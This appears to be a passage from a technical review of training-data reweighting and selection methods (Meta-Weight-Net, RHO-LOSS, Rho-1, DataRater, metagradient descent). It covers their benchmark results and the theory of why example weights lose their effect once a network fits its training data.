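In one experiment, a linear classifier was trained on 8,000 images of the ten digits, 90% of them with wrong labels. At this rate every label is equally likely for every image, so the training labels alone contain no information, and the 800 correctly labeled images can be identified only by using the clean held-out images. The result depended on the ratio of the weights' learning rate to the model's. At very low ratios, the weights barely moved and accuracy stayed near chance (10%). Between 0.1 and 100, the method found the correctly labeled images and came close to the accuracy of a model trained on those 800 alone. At higher ratios, the weights concentrated on fewer and fewer images, eventually on only one, and accuracy fell.

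Updating the weights slowly prevents the collapse, but convergence took about 1,000 times as long at a ratio of 0.1 as at 100. Ivanova and Ablin found only a narrow range of settings that were both fast and accurate, and suggest that this difficulty helps explain why people seldom use data reweighting.

### A weak signal for the weighting network

A weighting network smooths the weights, but it can still give one example a large share of the total. Du, Zhao and Li (2026), in *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection*, show that when weights must add up to 1, an example gains weight only if its gradient aligns with the validation gradient better than the current weighted average does. Each gain raises that average, which makes it harder for other examples to gain weight. In their experiments, one example in a batch of 64 or 256 received between 5% and 25% of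 the total weight.

The gradient for the weighting network then depends heavily on which example dominates the batch. Du and colleagues measured this gradient's signal-to-noise ratio (the squared length of the average gradient divided by the variance) and found it was about ten times lower than for the image classifier.

They propose larger batches and more informative inputs. Their weighting network takes as input an image's similarity to its neighbours in the training and validation sets, its distance from the centre of its class, how often a separate classifier learned and then forgot it, and whether it is real or synthetic. These inputs could help the network distinguish C from D, because D would be unlike the validation examples that share its recorded label.

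The tests used four image benchmarks, including Waterbirds and CelebA, with synthetic images added to the training data. The validation and test images came from the same distribution, which differed from that of the training images.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No selection | 68.3 |
| Meta-Weight-Net (batch of 64, loss as the only input) | 68.8 |
| Keeping images that a classifier trained on the validation set accepts | 70.9 |
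| New inputs, batch of 64 | 71.0 |
| Loss as the only input, batch of 1,024 | 69.9 |
| Raw image as the input, batch of 1,024 | 68.2 |
| New inputs, batch of 1,024 | 73.8 |

Each change helps alone, and the two together help more. The larger batch needs much more memory, but a batch of 256 fits on one GPU and still reached 72.7%. With only five validation images per class, the average over three benchmarks was 61.5%, compared with 65.4% for the full validation set, 57.8% for no selection and 57.0% for Meta-Weight-Net. The main comparison does not include a classifier fine-tuned on the validation images. Such a classifier did well in the earlier imbalance experiments, so fine-tuning might be a simpler way to get some of the gain.

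### Fewer weights, and the right validation data

Language models are trained on too many examples to give each its own weight, so recent work often gives one weight to each source. Using fewer weights also lowers the risk of overfitting. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) learns weights for groups of prompts and responses while fine-tuning a model with 1 billion parameters. Its validation set contains only responses that raters preferred, so the group of preferred responses should receive more weight.

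The learned weights need not match the mix of sources in the target, because the objective is to minimize held-out loss. *Select-then-differentiate* (2026) trained GPT-2 on Chinese and English instructions, with validation and test sets that were 60% Chinese. Before each weight update, its method picks the candidate model with the lowest validation loss. The method achieved the lowest test loss, although another method's weights were closer to 60:40.

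A more serious problem is a validation set that differs from the model's eventual use. Theoretical work usually assumes that this doesn't happen. For example, *Fine-grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) assumes that validation and test data have the same distribution. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) chose weights that gave language models with 32 and 70 billion parameters the lowest average validation perplexity, a measure that falls with the loss. The weights did not always give these models the best scores on other benchmarks, and for a model with 8 billion parameters a different weighting did better on average. The paper attributes this to differences between the validation set and the benchmark tasks.

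In the four-example model, the weights can be very sensitive to the validation example. If that example is (1.5, 0.5) instead of (0.5, 1.5), its label is still correct but depends mostly on the first feature. The one-step rule then gives A and B weights of 0.36 and 0.64 and discards C along with D. If the validation example is (0.5, 1.5) with the wrong label, the rule puts all the weight on D.

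## Scoring training data with held-out data

Comparing training gradients with a validation gradient takes a lot of computation because every candidate example needs its own gradient. Comparing two losses takes less. In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) score each example by its loss under the current model minus its loss under a reference model trained on held-out data. Their method, RHO-LOSS (reducible holdout loss selection), draws a large random batch at each step and trains on the highest-scoring tenth. The reference losses never change, so they can be computed and stored in a single pass over the data before training.

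### Why the difference measures usefulness

Let D be the data the model has already learned from, H the held-out labels and y the label of a candidate example. Suppose the model is Bayesian, so that it averages over all parameter settings in proportion to how well they explain the data. Leaving the inputs out of the notation, we can write the joint probability of y and H in two ways:

p(y | D) p(H | D, y) = p(H | D) p(y | D, H).

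Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

ln p(H | D, y) − ln p(H | D) = −ln p(y | D) − [−ln p(y | D, H)].

The left-hand side is how much learning the candidate would lower the total held-out loss. The right-hand side is the candidate's loss under a model that has learned D, minus its loss under a model that has learned both D and H. The candidate therefore helps to predict the held-out data exactly as much as the held-out data help to predict the candidate, so computing the reduction in held-out loss does not require training on the candidate.

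The identity is exact, but the practical score rests on four approximations:

1. A single network trained by SGD replaces the Bayesian average, and it takes only one gradient step on each batch.
2. The reference model learns from H alone, not from D and H together.
3. The reference model is smaller than the model in training.
4. The method scores each example separately, although the whole batch changes the model at once.

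Mindermann and colleagues measured the effect of the first three approximations on handwritten digits with duplicates and 10% wrong labels. They started from an ensemble of five networks trained to convergence after every step. The rank correlation with the ensemble's scores was about 0.75 after the first approximation, 0.63 after the second and 0.51 after the third. The drop is partly because each version trains on different examples and so produces a different model, but the final score is still a rough estimate of the quantity in the derivation.

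In the four-example model, suppose training on the held-out data gives the reference model the parameters (0, 2), so it uses only the second feature.

| Example | Current loss | Reference loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (easy) | 0.05 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| B | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| C (hard but learnable) | 1.61 | 0.02 | 1.59 |
| D (wrong label) | 1.61 | 4.02 | −2.41 |

C ranks first. A scores low because the model has already learned it, and D scores low because its label conflicts with the held-out data. These scores depend on the reference model. If its parameters were (2, 0), it would use only the first feature, and C and D would both score −1.23.

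### RHO-LOSS on web photographs

The best-known result came from Clothing1M, the shop photographs labelled from sellers' text. A ResNet-50 reached 69% accuracy after 2 epochs with RHO-LOSS and after 30 with uniform sampling. Its final accuracy was 72% with RHO-LOSS and 70% with uniform sampling. Across several architectures, RHO-LOSS needed 18 times fewer steps on average to match uniform sampling's best accuracy. Selecting the examples with the highest losses gave 65% accuracy and selecting those with the highest gradient norms gave 64%, both worse than uniform sampling.

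Compute fell by a much smaller factor, 2.7, including the training of the reference model. Each step scores ten examples for every one it trains on. If a forward and backward pass together take three times as much compute as a forward pass alone, a step with selection takes 4.3 times as much as an ordinary one.

The reference model for Clothing1M learned from a tenth of the training photographs, including their noisy labels. The main model also trained on those photographs, so the data were not held out. This can still work, because a model cannot predict random label errors from other photographs. It should work less well if sellers consistently mislabel one type of garment as another, since the reference model would learn that mistake.

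On smaller datasets, RHO-LOSS had the advantage of extra data. For CIFAR-10, Mindermann and colleagues trained the reference model on half of the training images, which the uniform baseline never used. But they found similar speed-ups without extra data when they trained one reference model on each half and used it to score the other. Their results with wrong labels are also hard to explain by extra data alone. When they changed 10% of the CIFAR-100 labels, the accuracy of highest-loss selection fell from 42% to 4%, while that of RHO-LOSS fell only from 61% to 60%.

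These results are from 2022, and the gains did not carry over to the equal-budget pretraining runs in *No Train No Gain*, even though those runs did not count the compute for RHO-LOSS's reference model. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) removes the reference model and instead estimates the held-out loss through in-context learning, in which a language model learns from examples in its prompt.

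### Rho-1 and the choice of reference corpus

*Rho-1* (Lin, Gou et al., 2024) applies the same subtraction to individual tokens. The language model takes the whole text as input, but tokens outside the top 60% or 70% by score get weight 0 in the loss.

Lin and colleagues used the RHO-LOSS formula, but their reference model has a different role. Mindermann and colleagues trained theirs on a random sample of the same data, so the target was new data of the same kind. Lin and colleagues trained theirs on 0.5 billion tokens of curated and GPT-written mathematics, so that corpus became the implicit target. They used this model to select tokens from 14 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. A token scores high if the current model predicts it badly and the reference model predicts it well.

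The table gives average accuracy in percent on nine mathematics tasks before fine-tuning and seven after it. Every model processed 15 billion tokens of web pages.

| Model | All tokens | Selected tokens | All tokens, then fine-tuning | Selected tokens, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 21.6 | 38.1 | 50.7 | 56.9 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 55.8 | 66.2 | 72.6 | 75.3 |

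The gains of 16.5 and 10.4 points shrink to 6.2 and 2.7 once both models have trained on the same 69,000 worked problems. One explanation is that the selection passes on some of what the curated corpus contains, and that fine-tuning gives both models similar material. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on the web pages and the curated tokens together, which would settle this. When Lin and colleagues trained the reference model on the web pages instead and scored tokens by its loss and uncertainty, the gain was at most 3.3 points.

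Training on 60% of the tokens saves less than 40% of the compute. *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that the model still needs full forward and backward passes, and only the final classification layer does less computation.

An outside comparison found a more modest benefit. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on all tokens, on random tokens and on tokens chosen by Rho-1's rule. On the MATH benchmark, Rho-1's rule gave 14.7% accuracy, compared with 11.3% for random tokens and 16.7% for all tokens. Random selection preserved general ability just as well as Rho-1's rule. Their averages on four general benchmarks were 45.3% and 44.9%, compared with 40.8% for all tokens.

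Later work chooses the reference corpus to set the target. *Data Selection via Optimal Control for Language Models* (2024) tests a version of RHO-LOSS whose reference model was trained on LIMA, a small set of instructions with good answers. *CoLoR-Filter* (2024) describes a variant whose reference model was trained on data from the downstream task. *Replay on Demand* (2026) uses two reference models to teach a language model new material without losing the old. It compares the language model's loss on new text with the loss of a model adapted to the new material, and its loss on old text with the loss of the original model. Old text therefore scores high when the language model has begun to forget it.

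### Learning the scores by differentiating through training

Some methods use a reference model and a fixed formula to compute each example's score. Others, such as Meta-Weight-Net, learn the score by differentiating an outer loss through one or more training steps.

*DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) trains a 50-million-parameter network to rate texts. Within each batch, the weight of text i is e^(r_i) / Σ e^(r_j), where r_i is its rating. Eight language models, each with 400 million parameters, take two training steps with these weights. The method then updates the rater to lower the models' next-token loss on held-out text from the same corpus. After training, the rater filters out the lowest-rated texts.

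Calian and colleagues trained new models on filtered and unfiltered data for the same number of steps. The largest model had 1 billion parameters and trained on about 25 billion tokens. Lower is better for the two losses, and higher is better for HellaSwag and ARC Easy, two multiple-choice tests.

| Corpus and share discarded | Held-out loss | Loss on Wikipedia | HellaSwag (%) | ARC Easy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
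| The Pile, 75% | 2.08 → 2.03 | 2.35 → 2.24 | 41.5 → 46.2 | 43.2 → 44.9 |
| C4 before cleaning, 50% | 1.64 → 1.59 | 3.01 → 2.99 | 35.0 → 36.9 | 38.3 → 36.0 |
| C4, 10% | 2.64 → 2.63 | 2.95 → 2.97 | 50.3 → 50.8 | 42.1 → 43.2 |

Filtering helped most on the Pile, the least filtered corpus, and very little on C4, which its makers had already cleaned with hand-written rules. Across all corpora, model sizes and measures, results improved in 73 of 84 comparisons. In the best case, a 1-billion-parameter model matched the unfiltered baseline with 46.6% less compute, including the compute for rating texts but not for training the rater. Training the rater took 58.4% as much compute as training one such model, so even in the best case the method saves compute overall only from the second model onwards. There seems to be no independent replication, and a test at 1 billion parameters is weak evidence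 about today's largest models.

In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) differentiate through the entire training run instead of two steps. Computing the resulting derivative, the metagradient, normally requires storing every intermediate state of the model. Their algorithm saves a few states and recomputes the rest by repeating parts of the run. With T steps and a branching factor k, it stores about k log_k T states and runs 1 + log_k T times as many training steps. For 1,000 steps and k = 10, that means about 30 stored states and four times the training steps, plus the extra work of differentiating through each backward pass. Standard training routines often gave infinite or useless metagradients, so the researchers also had to change the networks, for example by scaling down the final output.

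They used metagradients to choose how often each example appears in the training set. On DataComp-small, a contest to select training data for an image-and-text model, their lead over the previous best method was about as large as that method's lead over random selection. The contest fixes the final training run but not the compute spent on selection, so this is not a gain at equal total compute. They also selected instruction data for Gemma-2B:

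| Training data | BBH, a reasoning test (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 35.2 | 41.2 |
| Chosen by LESS, an earlier selection method | 35.2 | 41.8 |
| Chosen by metagradients | 36.7 | 42.5 |

In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) split each training run into 1, 10 or 20 long segments and update the example weights after each one. They tested this on reward models, which learn from pairs of responses to predict which one people prefer. The training data were 155,577 votes from users of Arena, a site for comparing language models, and the target was a set of preferences about science, mathematics and code. On separate test pairs from the target domain, learned weights lowered the loss from 0.663 to 0.557.

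Driss and colleagues found that very short segments did significantly worse, while Calian and colleagues got similar results with two steps and with up to eight. These findings are compatible because even eight steps are a tiny part of a run with tens of thousands. However, long segments take more computation, and the method gave the best loss for its compute only after at least four full training runs.

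Both groups reduce this computation by learning the scores with small models. Driss and colleagues fitted a formula with 4,609 parameters that computes each example's weight from its text embedding. They fitted it using a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and its weights improved models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, even when the training examples were not ones it had been fitted on.

Du, Li and Yang (2026), in *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss*, are more sceptical about learned raters. When weights must add up to a fixed total, most of them shrink towards zero, so a rater that trains for too long can no longer tell good examples from bad ones. They also argue that such raters rely on easy features that may not hold for other data, and note that DataRater needed a separate rater for each corpus. Their claim that nobody had reported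 generalisation to unseen data is too strong, because DataRater's rater trained on at most about 16 million sequences, and filtering the Pile for the largest model meant rating about 49 million. However, Calian and colleagues did not show transfer between corpora.

In their alternative, they train one model on the training data and another on the training and validation data together, then fit the rater to the first model's loss minus the second's. This difference is close to the score that Mindermann and colleagues derived with Bayesian reasoning before they simplified the reference model.

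### Pretraining weights from the training loss alone

Several pretraining methods use no held-out data, and they differ in whether a higher loss raises or lowers the weight. *DataFlex* (2026) describes one by Sow and colleagues that gives more weight to texts with a higher loss and converges faster. *Beyond Data Schedule* gives less weight to whole domains with a higher loss, making each domain's weight proportional to 1/√ℓ, where ℓ is a running average of the domain's loss. If the loss on general text is four times the loss on mathematics, mathematics gets twice the weight. In the seven-to-one mixture described earlier, the rule settled at a ratio between 2 and 3, and its result was competitive with a fixed ratio of 2.

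Apart from the running averages and a common scale factor, this rule follows the gradient of Σ π_i √ℓ_i, where π_i is domain i's share of the tokens. The square root in this objective is not derived from any measure of performance on new data. If mathematics had had the higher loss, the rule would have lowered its weight, however much the developers cared about it.

*ToReMi* (2025) adjusts weights by topic, also using the training loss. *ESLM* (2025) selects tokens above a CVaR-style risk threshold. With 5% or 10% label noise, it still reached a lower validation loss sooner than standard training, even though the threshold would be expected to pick up corrupted labels. High-loss selection can therefore tolerate some noise, although it does not directly optimize validation loss.

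### Broad text or benchmarks as the target

Once held-out data determine the scores, someone has to choose those data.

| Method | Data that set the target | Kind of target |
|---|---|---|
| RHO-LOSS | Random sample of the training distribution | Broad |
| DataRater | Held-out text from the same corpus | Broad |
| Rho-1 | Curated mathematics, or instruction data for the general model | Narrow |
| Metagradient descent | Samples from or similar to the benchmark tasks | Benchmarks |
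| Segmented metagradients | Expert or science preferences | Narrow |

A broad target gives little weight to whatever is rare in the corpus. More than 97% of the Pile is English, and DataRater gave low ratings to multilingual text as well as to garbled characters and scanning errors. Mindermann and colleagues found a milder effect in a version of CIFAR-100 where 20 classes supplied 80% of the images. RHO-LOSS selected slightly fewer images from the other classes than uniform sampling did, which is appropriate when the goal is average accuracy on similar data but not when it is balanced error. Mindermann and colleagues suggest using an unbiased held-out set to correct this. A lower held-out loss also does not guarantee better results on every task. For example, ARC Easy accuracy fell on uncleaned C4.

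Choosing training data to improve benchmark results risks raising scores more than general ability. Engstrom and colleagues tuned 270,679 counts on a handful of benchmark samples and saw signs of overfitting. In Rho-1's mathematics run, the loss on unselected tokens rose significantly, although Lin and colleagues observed no harm. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025), which favours texts whose losses predict benchmark results, reports an average gain of 5.3 points on seven representative tasks and 3.1 points on fifteen. If the seven are among the fifteen, the other eight gained an average of only about 1.2 points.

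Recent methods use both kinds of target. *OPUS* (2026) uses a held-out set to select data at every pretraining step. *SkillRater* (2026) extends DataRater with benchmarks for separate abilities, such as reading text in images, and trains one rater for each. Calian and colleagues also tried human-curated conversations as a narrow target, and their rater then favoured forums and podcasts.

Tuning weights toward a narrow target is safer when the test differs from the data used to set the weights. Driss and colleagues chose weights so that a reward model would rank language models as people do, then tested it on language models left out of the tuning. Over nine such tests, the median rank correlation was 0.83 without weights and 0.95 with them. They also compared using scarce target data for weighting and for training. At every budget they tried, test loss was lowest when they kept 250 pairs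 to set the weights and trained on the rest.

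## Whether weights change the network that training ends with

Well-chosen weights help only if they change the trained network. A network that can fit every training example, including the mislabelled ones, can bring any weighted loss close to zero. The weights then affect the course of training, but they may not change which network it ends with. This matters because many different networks can fit the same training set and still disagree on new inputs.

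A linear model trained on examples A to D does not have this problem, because it cannot classify A, C and D all as labelled. It must fail to match at least one of those labels, and the weights influence which. A neural network could fit all four examples, including D's wrong label.

### Class weights that fade

Byrd and Lipton's experiments are the best-known evidence that weights can lose their effect. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. They reduced the weight of one class by factors of up to 256, trained for 1,000 epochs and tracked the share of test images that the network classified as dogs. Early in training, this share depended strongly on the weights. By the end, it had no clear relation to them, even when 5% of the training labels were wrong.

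Networks trained with different weights also tended to agree on individual images. For each of 17 weightings, Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine runs, and on average 82% of the 17 votes agreed on an image's label. Single runs that differed only in their random seed agreed 78% of the time. A majority vote varies less than a single run, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the weights mattered little by the end of training.

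In all of Byrd and Lipton's experiments, the differences between weightings began to disappear only long after the network had fitted every training example. When they fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, its predictions under the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle, while people typically fine-tune BERT for three or four.

An L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared length of the parameter vector to the loss, preserved part of the weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. After 1,000 epochs, the weights still affected a residual network trained with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, but not one trained without it. Byrd and Lipton could not explain this result. They also point out that when a developer relies on the L2 penalty, its strength determines how much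 the weights count, but the developer cannot work out the right strength from the importance ratio.

Removing examples had a more lasting effect than weighting them. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class, the network predicted the other class more often, and weights meant to offset the imbalance did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated the cat and dog experiments with three seeds per setting. The effect of the weights disappeared by about epoch 230. An L2 penalty restored some of it on balanced data but made no difference on imbalanced data.

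### Why the boundary stops depending on the weights

A case with two examples shows how this happens. Let a linear model have parameters (a, b), and let the two examples have label times features equal to (1, 0) and (0, 1). The model's scores for the recorded labels are then a and b, and the weighted logistic loss is

w₁ ln(1 + e^(−a)) + w₂ ln(1 + e^(−b)).

This loss has no minimum, because raising a or b always lowers it. When a is large, its term in the loss is close to w₁e^(−a), so gradient descent raises a at a rate of about w₁e^(−a). After training time t (the number of steps times the step size), a is about ln(w₁t), and b is about ln(w₂t). Both scores grow without limit, while the difference between them stays at about ln(w₁/w₂). The boundary between the classes depends only on a/b, which tends to 1 for any positive weights.

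The limit a = b is the maximum-margin separator, which makes the lowest score as high as possible for a parameter vector of a given length. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to this separator if a linear model can classify every training example correctly. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) that weights make no difference because giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and copies do not move the separator.

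However, convergence is extremely slow. If the weights are 100 and 1 and training starts at (0, 0), a/b is 2.0 at t = 100, 1.5 at t = 10,000 and still 1.25 at t = 100 million.

Xu and colleagues show how weights affect the speed in general. For n examples, they bound the distance between the model's current direction and the maximum-margin direction by a constant times

[ln n + KL(p*‖w) + M] / (γ* ln t),

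where γ* is the largest possible margin, M limits how extreme the weights can be, and the weights w add up to 1. The distribution p* puts all its weight on the examples closest to the maximum-margin boundary. Weights that resemble p* lower the bound, so emphasising hard examples may help training reach the usual separator sooner. If no linear model fits all the data, the weights do have a permanent effect, on the part of the solution that the inseparable examples determine.

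Xu and colleagues also bound a neural network's error on a target population. One term of the bound is the share of training examples with a margin below some value γ, where each example counts in proportion to its importance ratio. Another term grows with the difference between the training and target populations and shrinks as γ or n increases. The training weights appear in neither term, so they can lower the bound only by changing the trained network's margins. Giving more weight to examples with high importance ratios could lower it by increasing those examples' margins.

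### Weights that change during training

These results cover fixed weights, but many methods update the weights during training. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument to these methods, including most forms of distributionally robust optimisation.

The simplest case is linear regression with more parameters than examples. Each training step moves the parameters by a combination of the training inputs, and the weights affect only the proportions. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits every example from a given start. Any weighting that brings all the training errors to zero therefore ends at the same parameters. For example, with a single input (1, 1), a target of 2 and a start at (0, 0), training that fits the example ends at (1, 1) whatever its weight.

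Zhai and colleagues checked this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same linear model. A weak L2 penalty did not change this, but a penalty 100 times as strong kept the training loss above zero, and the three methods then produced different models.

For neural networks, the theorem depends on several assumptions:

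- The network is fully connected and very wide, so that it behaves almost like a linear model throughout training.
- The learning rate is small and training continues indefinitely.
- Each example's weight settles at a constant above zero.

Under these conditions and with a squared loss, the difference between the outputs of the weighted and unweighted networks shrinks to zero as the width grows. If the training loss still falls below ε with an L2 penalty, the outputs differ by at most a constant multiple of √ε. For classification, Zhai and colleagues prove that linear models converge to the maximum-margin separator. Their result for wide networks requires a penalty, because without one the parameters grow without limit and the linear approximation fails.

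The theorem fits what Sagawa and colleagues found on CelebA, where group DRO did no better than ordinary training until a strong penalty kept the network from fitting every example. But practical networks are not close to linear and are trained for a finite time, so the theorem does not show that weights are useless in an ordinary run. Zhai and colleagues reply that, on benchmarks of realistic distribution shifts, reweighting methods have not clearly beaten ordinary training even with early stopping. But weights can change a network without improving it, so this result does not show that they left the networks unchanged.

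### Losses that keep the weights effective

Wang and colleagues blame the shape of the loss. The logistic loss and cross-entropy fall exponentially as the score rises, which is why a weight of 100 adds only a constant to the score. They propose a loss that falls more slowly, equal to

1 / (z − β + 1)^α

for scores z above a threshold β. With α = 1, the ratio a/b in the two-example case tends to the cube root of w₁/w₂. Weights of 100 and 1 then give a permanent ratio of 4.6.

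The importance ratio is no longer the best weight for this loss. Wang and colleagues analysed two clusters of examples, one for each class, with a balanced test population. Their guarantee requires the weight of a rare example to be close to the cube of the imbalance ratio, or about 1,000 when the other class is 10 times as common. Under their assumptions, the test error can then approach zero in cases where the maximum-margin separator's error stays above one eighth. The cubed weights balance the gradients of the two clusters, but the weighted training loss no longer estimates the loss on the target population.

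They tested the idea on cats and dogs at a ratio of 10 to 1 and on a small part of CelebA. The table gives percent accuracy on balanced test sets, averaged over ten runs. The larger weights are the importance ratios raised to the power 1.5 for cats and dogs and 2 for CelebA.

| Weights and stopping point | Cats and dogs, cross-entropy | Cats and dogs, polynomial loss | CelebA, cross-entropy | CelebA, polynomial loss |
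|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, after a perfect fit | 60.5 | 56.4 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| Importance ratio, after a perfect fit | 57.8 | 60.4 | 79.3 | 80.7 |
| Larger weights, after a perfect fit | 57.4 | 63.0 | 78.7 | 82.7 |
| Importance ratio, stopped early | 62.5 | 63.4 | 84.9 | 84.0 |
| Larger weights, stopped early | 61.2 | 63.5 | 85.1 | 85.9 |

When networks were trained until they fit the training data perfectly, the weights improved accuracy only with the polynomial loss. With early stopping, ordinary weighted cross-entropy did about as well as the fully trained polynomial loss on cats and dogs, and better on CelebA. Early stopping is therefore an alternative to changing the loss, and may work better.

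Another option is to change the scores inside the loss. Logit adjustment adds a constant to a class's score. At high scores, this has the same effect as multiplying the weight by a constant, so its influence on the boundary should also fade. Multiplying the scores has a lasting effect. For example, if the loss in the two-example case uses a/2 in place of a, training tends toward a = 2b.

Wang and colleagues' comparison of tuned methods does not follow this theory closely. On cats and dogs, after a perfect fit, logit adjustment reached 66.9%, plain cross-entropy 60.5% and the polynomial loss 67.3%. The effect of logit adjustment should fade in the limit, but it still worked well here, presumably because the network was far from that limit. A loss that both adds to and multiplies the scores did best, at 69.3%, but reached only 58.6% with settings close to the published ones, so tuning mattered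 at least as much as the form of the loss.

Discarding examples from the larger groups also has a lasting effect, because it changes which examples the network has to fit. On the CelebA subset, discarding them raised worst-group accuracy from 43.1% to 72.1%, although results varied a lot between runs. On cats and dogs, discarding most of the cats lowered accuracy slightly, to 58.5%.

### What the weights do before they fade

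Weighting works with early stopping because it changes the order in which a network learns. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With equal weights, the network distinguished the common digits from each other by step 40 and from the rare ones by step 150, but it did not distinguish the two rare digits from each other until step 183. With inverse-frequency weights, it made all three distinctions by about step 70.

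They explain this with a simplified model that has a squared loss and can fit any labels. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the model takes √R times as long to learn the last distinction as the first. Weights proportional to one over the square root of class frequency reduce this factor to at most √2, however large R is. For R = 100, the last distinction takes 10 times as long as the first without weights and 1.3 times as long with them. Training ends at the same solution with or without the weights. The model describes only the training data, so it does not show when to stop training for the best test accuracy.

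The timing may also help explain why Cao and colleagues got better results on long-tailed CIFAR when they introduced class weights only for the last 40 of 200 epochs, since the effect of the weights then had less time to fade.

### Language models that do not fit their data

Large language models are usually trained on most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, and they do not come close to fitting it. Even a perfect model would have a positive loss, because most passages could continue in several ways. The argument about separable data therefore does not apply directly. If a model is too small to do equally well on every kind of text, the example weights can influence which kinds it predicts better.

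In Li and colleagues' pretraining experiments, weighting still had an effect at the end of long runs. With the mixture of text fixed, raising the weight of mathematics kept improving mathematical reasoning, but large weights eventually lowered scores on general knowledge. They also tested their automatic rule, which gives less weight to domains with a higher loss, on a mixture of general text, mathematics and code. Its average gain over equal weights on five benchmarks was 5.9 points after 120 billion tokens and 7.8 points after 240 billion. Most of these results, too, come from single runs.

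These experiments do not show that the weights would change the result of unlimited training. Li and colleagues' theory treats each domain's weight as a learning rate for that domain. In the theory, one setting of the parameters brings the loss on every domain to zero, so the weights change only how far the loss on each domain has fallen when training stops. This distinction matters little to a developer with a fixed budget, because people will use the model that exists when the budget runs out.

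Even when weights have a lasting effect, it may be small. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025), importance weights on the pretraining tasks slightly improved performance under large shifts for one family of task distributions and made almost no difference for another. Fine-tuning for many epochs on a small dataset is closer to Byrd and Lipton's setting, and the effect of the weights is more likely to fade there.

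### The same limits for rules of thumb and learned weights

None of these arguments depends on how a method chooses its weights. The focal loss has no lasting effect in the two-example case either. With γ = 2, the loss falls like e^(−3a) at high scores, so both scores grow like (ln t)/3 and their ratio again tends to 1.

Weights learned from validation data face the same problem. If training leads to the same network for all positive weights, the validation loss does not depend on the weights, so every choice of positive weights solves the bilevel problem equally well. In a network that fits every example exactly, each training gradient ∇ℓ_i is zero, so by the influence formula a slight change to a weight has no effect on the validation loss. The one-step rule and Meta-Weight-Net avoid this because they measure the effect of each weight during training, while the gradients are still large.

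Learning the weights from the training loss does not solve the problem. Xu and colleagues trained a weighting model and a classifier together to minimise the weighted training loss, keeping the weights within fixed limits. At first the weights were larger for examples with small margins, but they then all drifted towards the same constant.

A weight of exactly zero is different, because the network never has to fit that example. Driss and colleagues' theoretical results on the benefits of weighting towards a target concern this case, since they compare subsets of a fixed size. A small positive weight only delays the fit. In the two-example case, an example with a weight of 0.01 takes about 100 times as long to reach a given high score as one with a weight of 1. In a run of ordinary length, giving a mislabelled example a small weight may work as well as removing it, but the network would still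 fit the wrong label if training ran long enough. Developers who use held-out data to choose weights should also use that data to choose the stopping point and the strength of any penalty, because these determine how much the weights affect the final network.
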